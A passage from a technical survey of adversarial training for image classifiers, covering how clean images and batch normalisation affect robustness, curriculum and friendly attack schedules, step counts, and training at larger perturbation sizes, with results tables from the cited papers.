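where a and b are numbers learned in training. After training, the network may receive images one at a time, so it uses running averages of the mean and variance saved during training.

Clean and adversarial images can produce different values in the same channel. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and standard deviation 3 on adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1. The two groups' variances average 5, and the batch variance is 6 because each group's mean is 1 away from the batch mean, which adds 1. The batch standard deviation is therefore √6, or about 2.45.

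| Statistics used | Clean images after rescaling | Adversarial images after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each group | mean 0, s.d. 1 | mean 0, s.d. 1 |
| Shared, half clean | mean −0.41, s.d. 0.41 | mean 0.41, s.d. 1.22 |
| From adversarial images only | mean −0.67, s.d. 0.33 | mean 0, s.d. 1 |

With shared statistics, neither group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after normalization. The learned a and b cannot correct this for both groups, because the groups share them too. The clean images would need a = 2.45 and b = 1, and the adversarial images would need a = 0.82 and b = −0.33. Leaving out clean images fixes the scale for adversarial images but makes it worse for clean ones.

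The numbers in this example are invented, but Xie and Yuille measured a difference in the same direction. When they recorded separate statistics for clean and adversarial images in a trained network, the adversarial images had larger means and variances.

### Removing clean images on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, with 30-step PGD at ε = 16 and a step size of one pixel level. For each image, the attack targeted a random wrong class. It started from the clean image with probability 0.2 and otherwise from a random point within the allowed range. They kept the adversarial images in every batch and removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the clean ones.

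The test attack had the same ε, step size and random choice of target, but ran for up to 2,000 steps, which made the search more thorough without making the perturbation larger.

| Clean share of the batch | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| 44% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 54.6% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
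| 38% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 52.1% | 40.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| 29% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 40.2% | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| 17% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 51.5% | 40.6% | 34.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

Under attacks of 10 or 20 steps, the half-clean network was more robust than the one trained without clean images. At 100 steps, the network trained without clean images was more robust, and at 2,000 steps it was ahead by 18.3 points. Someone who tested with 20 steps, a common choice, would have picked the half-clean network for both its clean accuracy and its robustness.

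The half-clean network was still losing accuracy between 500 and 2,000 attack steps, so a longer attack might lower its accuracy further. The other network lost only 0.4 points over the same range. The half-clean network's slow decline is consistent with partial gradient masking.

Removing all the clean images lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points. Robustness was lowest at a clean share of 38% and didn't improve steadily as the share fell, so removing a few clean images from the training data of a network of this kind may bring no benefit.

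Even 39.2% is a generous estimate of robustness, because the test attack targeted a class chosen at random from the 999 wrong ones. An attacker who could choose the easiest wrong class could succeed more often.

Including a large share of clean images also made robustness depend much more on the number of steps in the training attack. Without clean images, cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 35.9%. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the same cut lowered it from 20.9% to zero. Xie and Yuille increased the step size for the shorter attack, so five steps could still reach the limit at ε = 16. The network trained with five steps and half clean images still had 41.5% accuracy under a 10-step attack, so testing with only 10 steps would not have revealed the failure.

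Adversarial logit pairing adds a loss term that pushes the network's scores for a clean image and its adversarial version closer together. It raised the half-clean network's accuracy under the 2,000-step attack only from 20.9% to 23.0%.

### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Clean images could have weakened the network by taking up weight in the loss or by disturbing batch normalisation. To distinguish these explanations, Xie and Yuille gave the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Both kinds of image shared all other weights and still contributed equally to the loss.

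With the adversarial set switched on, the network kept 38.3% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, only 0.9 points below the network trained without clean images. Shared normalisation therefore accounts for nearly all of the 18.3-point difference. Competition between the two losses over the remaining weights seems to have mattered much less.

Separate statistics do not give one network both high clean accuracy and high robustness, though. The same network reached about 79% clean accuracy with its clean statistics, but 64.4% with its adversarial statistics. At test time, the operator does not know whether an image is adversarial, and so has to use one set of statistics for all images or combine the two.

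Group normalisation avoids the choice between clean accuracy and robustness. It computes the mean and variance within groups of channels for one image at a time, so other images in the batch have no effect. A ResNet-152 trained with group normalisation on half clean and half adversarial images had 67.5% accuracy on clean images and 39.0% under the 2,000-step attack. Its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than that of the batch-normalised network trained only on adversarial images, and its robustness was almost the same.

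Two further experiments clarify what normalisation contributes:

- Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch-normalisation layers on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. The reverse did not work: a network trained on clean images still had 0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack after they retrained its normalisation layers on adversarial images. The filters that detect patterns in the image had to learn from adversarial images too.
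- In the network trained without clean images, the variance in individual batches still differed from the saved running average late in training. Using the saved averages for the last 10 epochs removed this mismatch between training and testing, and raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 42.2%.

Mixed batches do not always cause this problem. Xie and Yuille found that at ε = 8, a batch-normalised ImageNet network could withstand long attacks even with clean images in its training batches. They also cite earlier work that found the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They attribute this to a smaller gap between clean and adversarial statistics when perturbations are smaller or datasets are simpler.

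This matters for randomised schedules because drawing ε between 0 and 16 puts perturbations of many sizes in the same batch. If the gap in statistics grows with ε, the rare large perturbations would pass through normalisation layers fitted mostly to clean and slightly altered images. Xie and Yuille used one ε per network, so their experiments don't measure this effect. Group normalisation would avoid it because it computes statistics separately for each image.

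### Training without normalisation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, left out the normalisation layers altogether. Their method, NoFrost, uses a version of ResNet that keeps its internal values stable by standardising the weights of each layer instead of the values passing through it. They trained on ImageNet with 10-step PGD at ε = 8 and weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally.

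The table shows their results for 50-layer networks at ε = 8 under ordinary PGD and under Auto-PGD from the AutoAttack suite.

| Normalisation | Training images | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Clean only | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Batch | Half clean | 59.28% | 13.57% | 7.80% |
| None | Clean only | 75.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| None | Half clean | 74.06% | 22.45% | 11.96% |

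Removing normalisation raised both clean and robust accuracy when combined with half-clean training. It did not make a network robust by itself, since the version trained only on clean images failed completely. The advantage shrank against a stronger attack, a fast version of AutoAttack that runs Auto-PGD with two different losses. NoFrost kept 9.36% accuracy under this attack, and the batch-normalised network kept 6.23%.

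At least some of NoFrost's 15-point lead in clean accuracy may come from an unusually weak baseline. That baseline, Wang and colleagues' half-clean, batch-normalised network, lost almost 17 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. Xie and Yuille's corresponding network lost less than one point, although it trained at twice the ε. The two studies differ in network depth, batch size and training attack, any of which could explain the gap.

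Wang and colleagues also tested a 26-layer network with separate batch-normalisation sets for clean and adversarial images. They ran each image through both sets and took a weighted average of the class scores. With all the weight on the clean set, the network had 69.71% clean accuracy and no robustness to Auto-PGD. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial set, it had 57.08% clean accuracy and 6.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD. A 26-layer NoFrost network, which doesn't require choosing a weight, reached 70.13% clean accuracy and 6.34% under Auto-PGD.

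Instance normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each channel of each image, helped much less here than group normalisation had in the earlier study. The half-clean 26-layer network had 56.78% clean accuracy and 11.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD with instance normalisation, compared with 52.65% and 10.55% with batch normalisation. The earlier study had found that mixed batches cause less trouble at ε = 8, which may explain why robustness improved so little.

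Most of these tests used 20 steps, but in the ImageNet results at ε = 16, the damage from clean images appeared only under longer attacks. Wang and colleagues ran a 50-step attack on NoFrost networks trained and tested at smaller perturbation sizes. Increasing the steps from 10 to 50 lowered accuracy from 48.60% to 48.23% at ε = 2, and from 36.14% to 36.05% at ε = 4. These results are reassuring for small perturbations, but they don't show how the ε = 8 network would perform under hundreds of steps.

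### Clean images and larger perturbations

Some researchers still train on equal shares of clean and adversarial images. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) made half of each training batch adversarial by default in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, which studies whether networks that are easy to compress are also easier to attack. Their adversarial training experiments on CIFAR-10 used ε = 8/255, and earlier work had found mixed batches safe on that dataset. The same default would be riskier on ImageNet at ε = 16, at least with batch normalisation.

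Changing the normalisation or the share of clean examples doesn't give a network any training examples with perturbations larger than its largest ε. Wang and colleagues attacked 26-layer networks trained at ε = 8, using PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class with perturbation sizes from 8 to 16. NoFrost kept its advantage over the other training methods across this range, but a network can remain more accurate than others even after losing most of its own accuracy.

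A small experiment by Durgule shows how steep the loss can be. He trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2 on the 0–1 pixel scale. He weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally for both, then tested them with 20-step PGD, using three random starts.

| Perturbation size in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
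|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained at ε = 0.1 failed on most images when the perturbation doubled. It has no batch-normalisation layers, so mixing the statistics of clean and adversarial examples cannot explain the failure. A larger share of clean examples would be unlikely to help, because it shifts training towards ε = 0 and away from the largest perturbations.

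With the same share of clean examples, training at ε = 0.2 instead raised accuracy at that size by 60 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. The network was also slightly more accurate at ε = 0.1 than the one trained at that size. These results come from one small network design on an easy dataset, and clean accuracy may fall much more on harder images.

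## Mixing attacks with different step counts

A training batch can mix clean images with attacks of different step counts. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divided the batch equally among all step counts from 0 to a maximum, with 0 steps meaning a clean image. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had 73% accuracy against attacks of up to seven steps, the most used in its training. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the tests added longer attacks and other kinds of search at the same ε.

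### A curriculum of longer and longer attacks

Cai and colleagues wanted to stop networks from overfitting to the training attack. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD from the start, its robust accuracy on test images peaked at around 45% and then declined, while its robust accuracy on training images kept rising. They therefore began with clean images and lengthened the attack one step at a time. They called each stage a lesson:

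1. In lesson l, train for an epoch on images altered by l-step PGD.
2. Measure the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly under every attack from 0 to l steps.
3. When that share has not risen for ten epochs, restore the best weights and move to lesson l + 1.
4. Stop after lesson K.

K is 7 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and 10 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, at ε = 12/255.

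Their version of PGD starts from the clean image and uses a step size of ε/k, which makes it FGSM when k = 1. The steps always add up to exactly ε, so a short attack can reach as far as a long one. But a pixel moves the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. In a seven-step attack at ε = 8, one reversed step leaves the pixel at most 5.7 levels from its original value. The seven steps of size 2 that Mądry and colleagues used add up to 14 levels, so a pixel can still reach the limit of 8 after a reversed step.

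This step-size rule can produce a weak attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) ran ten-step PGD on classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. Larger steps made the attack stronger, and at 0.05 and above it was stronger than FGSM. The conventional step size, the maximum ε divided by the number of steps, was 0.01 and gave one of the weakest attacks.

With the curriculum alone, a network could lose robustness to attacks it had previously resisted, which Cai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. After lesson 7 on SVHN, a 50-layer network had almost 100% accuracy against six-step and seven-step attacks, but during lesson 9 its accuracy against the six-step attack fell below 10%.

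Forgetting of this kind is also evidence that the network was never robust at that ε and had instead learned to classify the particular images that attacks of one length produced. If no perturbation within ε could fool it, the number of steps would make no difference. If a nine-step attack always found a loss at least as high as a six-step attack did, a network trained against nine steps would also resist six.

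### The batch at lesson 7

Batch mixing counters the forgetting by keeping the shorter attacks in training. In lesson l, the loss is

(1 / (l + 1)) · Σᵢ₌₀ˡ E₍x,y₎ L(θ, A(x; ε, i), y)

where A(x; ε, i) is the image that i-step PGD returns. Cai and colleagues used batches of 200 images, which at l = 7 divide into eight groups of 25.

| Steps | Images | Step size at ε = 8 | Gradients for the attack |
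|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 8.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 4.0 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 2.7 | 75 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.6 | 125 |
| 6 | 25 | 1.3 | 150 |
| 7 | 25 | 1.1 | 175 |

The attacks on this batch need 700 gradient computations, half as many as attacking all 200 images with seven steps would need. The share of clean images falls as the curriculum advances, from 100% in lesson 0 to 50% in lesson 1, 25% in lesson 3 and 12.5% in lesson 7.

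Drawing k uniformly from 0 to 7 for each image would give the same average loss over many batches, and so the same training objective, but the group sizes would vary between batches. The number of clean images would have a standard deviation of about 4.7, so most batches would contain between 16 and 34. The exact mixture removes this noise from the weight updates.

Drawing a single k for each batch also keeps the average the same, but one batch in eight would be entirely clean. A given step count would be missing from 20 consecutive batches about 7% of the time, which could allow some forgetting. Batch normalisation would also compute its statistics from one kind of image at a time instead of a blend. Cai and colleagues did not compare their exact mixture with either kind of random draw.

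### What batch mixing added

Cai and colleagues scored each network in two ways. The first score counts an image as correct if the network withstands every attack with 0 to K steps. The second, empirical worst-case accuracy, applies the same test to a wider set of attacks: PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), and attacks computed on other networks. The last column of the table shows worst-case accuracy when the network also rounds each pixel value to 4 bits (16 levels) before classifying the image. All figures are for the 50-layer network.

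| Dataset | Training | 0 to K steps | All attacks | All attacks, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed K steps | 45.78% | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing without curriculum | – | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Curriculum and mixing | 73.36% | 2.85% | 65.93% |
| SVHN | Fixed K steps | 19.59% | 19.59% | 19.59% |
| SVHN | Curriculum | 10.72% | 0.00% | 62.39% |
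| SVHN | Mixing without curriculum | – | 32.65% | 72.67% |
| SVHN | Curriculum and mixing | 79.02% | 0.43% | 75.66% |

Adding mixing to the curriculum raised accuracy within the training range by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 68 points on SVHN, where the forgetting had been severe. It gave no protection outside that range, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered worst-case accuracy from 41.09% to 2.85%. Worst-case accuracy fell similarly for DenseNet-161, a 161-layer network, from 41.40% to 1.20%.

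The wider test set includes C&W and transferred attacks as well as longer PGD, but Cai and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to attacks stronger than those in training. Step count alone can make a large difference. One of their baselines, a DenseNet-161 trained on SVHN with a fixed ten steps, had 88% accuracy under ten-step PGD, 9% under 50 steps and 5% under 100, all at ε = 12/255. For the comparison with their own method, they instead used weights from the point in training with the highest worst-case accuracy on validation images, which scored 40% to 50% under every strong attack.

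Mixing without a curriculum is the closest of these methods to an ordinary randomised schedule, because the range of step counts stays the same throughout training. It had lower worst-case accuracy than the fixed step count in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the 50-layer network on SVHN, where the baseline had barely learned. On CIFAR-10, mixing scored 38.69% and 33.82% on the two networks, against 45.39% and 46.18% for a fixed seven steps. Mixing may have improved clean accuracy, but the paper doesn't report it for these networks.

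The lack of a random start may help explain the overfitting. For a given clean image and set of weights, k-step PGD always returns the same result, so l = 7 gives at most seven altered versions of the image. The network can learn to classify those seven correctly while remaining vulnerable to others within ε. An attack with a different step size soon takes a different path. *SORA* (2026) measured an extreme case in networks after catastrophic overfitting, where the second step of a PGD attack was almost perpendicular to the first.

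### How much depends on rounding

The main results of Cai and colleagues, 69.27% on CIFAR-10 and 75.66% on SVHN, come from the full method with rounding. Without rounding, most of that robustness disappears, including 63 of the 66 points for the 50-layer CIFAR-10 network. With rounding, adding mixing to the curriculum improved results by between 3 and 13 points across the two datasets and two networks.

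Cai and colleagues argue that rounding shrinks the space an attacker can search. At ε = 8/255, the allowed range for a pixel is about as wide as one of the 16 levels, so a pixel value can usually round to only two levels. They expect longer attacks to produce mostly the same rounded images as shorter ones, which the network has already learned. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two options for each still allow 2³⁰⁷² different images.

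Gradient masking could also account for some of the improvement, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had easily broken quantisation used on its own, but they do not describe how their gradient attacks handled the rounding. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) tested a similar defence more carefully. It identified the quantisation layer as the main source of masking and computed perturbations as if the layer left the image unchanged. Without a test of that kind, the 66% does not establish robustness to an attacker who knows the whole defence.

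The full method lowered clean accuracy from 94.31% to 88.49% for the 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, and by less than half a percentage point on SVHN. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, later retested curriculum adversarial training under standardised conditions and found that it often had better clean accuracy than ordinary PGD training, but no consistent advantage in robustness.

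### Dynamic training

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, object to the use of step count as a measure of strength. More steps may overshoot a good perturbation, and attacks with the same number of steps can differ widely in how close they come to the highest loss. Their alternative measures how much further the loss could rise if it were linear around the current adversarial image x′. With g as the gradient of the loss at x′ and x as the clean image, the measure is

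c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

The term ε‖g‖₁ is the greatest increase that a perturbation within ε could achieve along this gradient, and ⟨x′ − x, g⟩ is the part the attack has already achieved. Suppose ε = 8 and raising one pixel by one level adds 0.01 to the loss. That pixel contributes nothing to c if the attack has already raised it by 8 levels, 0.06 if the attack has raised it by 2, and 0.16 if the attack has lowered it by 8.

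A lower c means the attack has converged better. When Wang and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 adversarial images by c, the network's accuracy was lowest where c was lowest. But a low c doesn't always mean the attack has converged, because c is also 0 wherever the gradient rounds to zero, as Croce and Hein saw with very confident networks.

Wang and colleagues also found that well-converged attacks can do harm early in training. Replacing the first 20 epochs of PGD with FGSM improved the final robustness of a small CIFAR-10 network. Their dynamic training therefore starts with a loose target for c and tightens it every epoch:

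c_t = max(c_max − t · c_max/T′, 0)

In epoch t, the attack on an image stops once its c is at or below c_t, or after ten steps. The CIFAR-10 run lasted 120 epochs, with c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, so c_t is 0.25 at epoch 50, 0.05 at epoch 90 and 0 from epoch 100. Images whose attacks converge slowly get more steps, so the step count k varies within a batch.

A convergence proof supports the late tightening. If every training attack reaches c ≤ δ, longer training brings the weights close to a point where the worst-case loss stops improving, up to an error proportional to δ. The proof assumes that the loss within ε of each image has the shape of a single smooth hill, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. The proof also covers only the progress of training, not accuracy on new images.

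On an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, both curricula helped less as the test attack became more thorough. The attack in the C&W column is 30 steps of PGD with a loss that compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes.

| Training | Clean | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ten steps | 66.31% | 44.39% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Rising step count | 72.40% | 45.54% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
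| Dynamic | 72.17% | 48.06% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

Training with a rising step count beat training with a fixed one by 1.2 points against a ten-step attack and by 0.1 against a twenty-step attack, but did slightly worse against C&W. These margins are far smaller than the more than 20 points that Cai and colleagues reported on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues describe their version of the curriculum only as PGD with a gradually increasing number of steps, without mentioning batch mixing or quantisation.

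Accuracy was higher when the attacker had no access to the weights. Under 20-step PGD computed on a separately trained network, the dynamic network had 72.02% accuracy and the fixed-step network had 65.60%. Each score is within a point of that network's clean accuracy, so the six-point gap mostly reflects the dynamic network's better classification of unperturbed images.

### Friendly adversarial training

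The number of steps needed to fool a network varies from image to image. Durgule recorded the step at which a 20-step attack at ε = 0.1 first succeeded on Fashion-MNIST. An undefended network typically failed after the first step. A network trained at ε = 0.1 misclassified some images early in the attack but still classified others correctly after many steps.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which searches for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by a chosen margin. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, even if the network already misclassifies a much weaker one.

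The attack runs until the network misclassifies the image, then takes τ more steps, up to a total of K. With K = 10, an image that fools the network after three steps gets three steps if τ = 0 and five if τ = 2, and an image that never fools it gets all ten. When τ = 0, a clean image that the network already misclassifies gets no steps, so the share of training images left clean equals the network's error rate on them before any attack, which falls as it learns. The average number of steps rises over training without a preset schedule, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool.

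Zhang and colleagues argue that full-length attacks can push images of one class deep into the region of another, where no classifier can easily separate them. They plotted the internal outputs of a small network for images of birds and deer. The two classes overlapped heavily under 20-step PGD, but remained mostly separate when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

When Zhang and colleagues varied τ from 0 to 10, robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling beyond τ = 2. For a large CIFAR-10 network, they set τ to 0 at the start and raised it by one at epochs 50 and 90. The table gives results at ε = 8/255. They took the first three rows from earlier work by Wang and colleagues and followed the same test procedure for their own results.

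| Training | Clean | C&W | 20-step PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seven steps | 87.30% | 46.80% | 45.80% | 56.10% |
| Rising step count | 77.43% | 42.28% | 46.06% | 57.17% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 47.27% | 48.70% | 63.53% |
| Friendly | 89.34% | 46.82% | 46.13% | 65.52% |

Friendly training had the highest clean accuracy and almost exactly the same robustness to 20-step PGD and C&W as fixed seven-step training. Dynamic training gained 2.9 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.5 under C&W. All three alternatives look best under FGSM, the weakest attack.

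In an independent test, the friendly stopping rule lowered accuracy more under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applied the rule to an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with three schedules for raising τ. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%. Accuracy under PGD fell from 53.6% to between 52.7% and 53.2%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

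Pang and colleagues also found that a small change in weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, changed robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Cai, Wang and Zhang each used a different weight decay, so an advantage of two or three points in one paper over another may have little to do with the attack schedule.

### Recent tests of step count

Newer experiments suggest that adding steps often changes the result less than changing how the attack searches. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) tested a network trained with ordinary PGD and found that accuracy fell from 23.36% under ten steps to 22.78% under 50, but to 17.04% under AutoAttack. *MemLoss* (2025) likewise reports only a nominal decline on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from more steps or more random restarts.

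The gap between PGD and a full suite of attacks can be small. On ImageNet, plain PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by an ensemble of attacks, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). When *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) varied the attack from 10 to 500 steps, networks trained with two earlier methods, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply instead of levelling off early. Networks trained with the paper's own method held up better.

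Longer attacks in training also seem to bring diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues (2019) found that going from 10 to 40 training steps of size ε/6 made almost no difference to robustness, since 12 such steps can already cross the whole allowed range. *TAET* (2025) tried fixed counts from 5 to 40 on a dataset in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Robustness to FGSM and C&W improved up to about 30 steps, but the time per epoch grew from 54 seconds at 5 steps to 208 at 30, and the paper recommends 10 steps as a compromise. These experiments compared only fixed counts, so they don't show whether a mixture would do better.

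### More steps at the same ε

Cai, Wang and Zhang varied the number of steps to improve robustness within a fixed perturbation limit. Wang and colleagues remark in passing that all the defences they compared tend to have similarly low robustness once the test ε exceeds the training ε. They give no numbers for this, and their plots for networks trained at 8/255 cover only test ε from 2/255 to 8/255.

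The remark fits how the attacks work. PGD stays within ε however many steps it takes, so it can't cause a higher loss than the worst image in that range. A larger ε adds images that no attack with the smaller ε could produce, regardless of its step count.

For the linear classifier in the first section, the margin on the example image reaches 0 at ε = 8. The classifier is still right at ε = 7 even if the attacker takes a thousand steps, but a single step is enough to make it misclassify the image at ε = 9. Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 likewise lost most of its accuracy when the perturbation size was doubled, although the attack took no more steps.

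## Larger and gradually rising perturbation sizes

The simplest way to prepare a network for larger perturbations is to train it at a larger ε, since more attack steps at the same ε do not help. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. A network trained at 8/255 had 18% accuracy at 16/255. Extending the training to 16/255 raised this to 32% but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 75%.

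Adversarial training can use the larger perturbation size ε from the start, switch to it late in training, or raise ε gradually. The choice matters because training from scratch at a large ε can fail even when the network could learn to withstand perturbations of that size.

### Doubling and quadrupling ε

Shaeiri and colleagues took a 50-layer network trained at 8/255 and trained it for five more epochs at 16/255 or 32/255. They trained against PGD with a step size of 2/255 and increased the number of steps in proportion to ε, from 10 at 8/255 to 20 at 16/255 and 40 at 32/255. They tested with 200 steps. The first row of the table is a baseline from earlier work.

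| Perturbation size in training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Extending training to perturbations of 16/255 raised accuracy under attack by 14 points at that size and 3 points at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Extending it to 32/255 raised accuracy at 32/255 by 15 points but lowered clean accuracy by 54 points. The gain at 32/255 is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack.

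These figures may be too high. Shaeiri and colleagues ran stronger attacks on their MNIST networks but not on their CIFAR-10 networks, reasoning that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already low. Stronger attacks could still have lowered it further.

On MNIST, training with a larger perturbation size did not reduce clean accuracy. A network trained at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale had 98% clean accuracy, 91% accuracy against attacks at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4. Five more epochs of training at 0.4 raised accuracy to 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4, while clean accuracy stayed at 98%.

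### Why training from scratch can stall

When Shaeiri and colleagues trained from random weights at a large ε (above about 0.35 on MNIST), the loss remained high even on the training images. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference. Starting from a network trained only on clean images did not help either, but starting from one trained adversarially at a smaller ε did.

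A simple calculation suggests how training can get stuck. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image, and no attack can raise it. An untrained network begins near this point. To improve, it must start using patterns in the images, but a large perturbation can reverse a weak pattern and push the loss above 2.30, in which case ignoring the image would give a lower loss. A network that already relies on patterns strong enough to survive a smaller ε can build on them when ε rises.

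Shaeiri and colleagues looked for an obstacle of this kind by measuring the loss along a straight line between the initial weights θ₀ and the final weights θ₁:

θ(s) = (1 − s)θ₀ + sθ₁, for s from 0 to 1

With random initial weights on MNIST, the loss curve was convex for small ε, with no hump between the two ends, but became non-convex as ε grew. When the initial weights came from adversarial training at 0.3, the curve was close to convex again. The loss at the original ε also stayed low along the line, which suggests that the extra training searched only among networks already robust at that size. This would explain why five epochs were enough. This evidence is limited because training need not follow a straight line and could go around a hump.

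Direct training does not always fail at 16/255. *Make Some Noise* trained 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks from scratch at that size, using one-step attacks with extra safeguards. Its own method, N-FGSM, reached 62.9% clean accuracy and 19.0% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM also trained networks at 24/255, with 40.2% clean accuracy and 15.3% under a 50-step attack. The difficulty Shaeiri and colleagues had at 16/255 therefore depends partly on the training recipe.

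Extending training to too large an ε can also produce gradient masking. An MNIST network whose training was extended from ε = 0.3 to ε = 0.5 had 80% accuracy under the attack used in training, although an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image uniform grey. Its accuracy fell to 30% under an attack with 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% under an attack that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign. The network extended to ε = 0.4 lost almost no accuracy under the same attacks.

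### Raising ε a little at a time

Shaeiri and colleagues also tried a gradual schedule, which they call iterative adversarial training. On MNIST they began at ε = 0 and added 0.01 per epoch. When ε reached 0.4, the network had 98% accuracy on clean images, 95% against attacks at ε = 0.3 and 91% at ε = 0.4, slightly better than the network that jumped from 0.3 to 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they tested several linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. They do not explain why the results differed between the two datasets.

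Their theoretical results suggest one reason. They analysed images whose pixels take only two values and whose classes differ in how often each pixel takes each value. If the values are 0 and 1, rounding every pixel to the nearer value undoes any perturbation below 0.5. The best robust classifier is therefore as accurate as the best ordinary one for any ε below 0.5, and its accuracy drops to chance at 0.5. MNIST digits are mostly black or white, so a network that learns something like rounding when trained at ε = 0.1 has already learned most of what it needs to resist perturbations of 0.4.

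CIFAR-10 photographs have many intermediate pixel values, and rounding them would destroy information the classifier needs. The fall in clean accuracy from 87% to 75% and then 33% suggests that each larger perturbation size requires a different solution.

Overfitting may add to the problem, because a gradual schedule spends many epochs on adversarial images. *Make Some Noise* measured overfitting in a long run of N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a fixed 8/255, where robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% by the end. The jump to a larger size took only five epochs, which left less time for such a decline.

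### Catastrophic overfitting at larger sizes

Larger perturbation sizes in training make catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, more likely, because single-step training then uses one gradient to approximate the loss over a longer distance. Even two-step training can collapse. The collapse is hard to detect from clean accuracy, which usually stays high, or from accuracy under the training attack, which can even rise.

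*Make Some Noise* trained networks with several one-step methods at perturbation sizes of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, then tested them all at 8/255 using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Training method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 84.1% / 46.1% | 65.2% / 0.0% | 76.7% / 0.0% |
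| MultiGrad | 82.3% / 47.3% | 75.3% / 50.0% | 71.4% / 0.0% |
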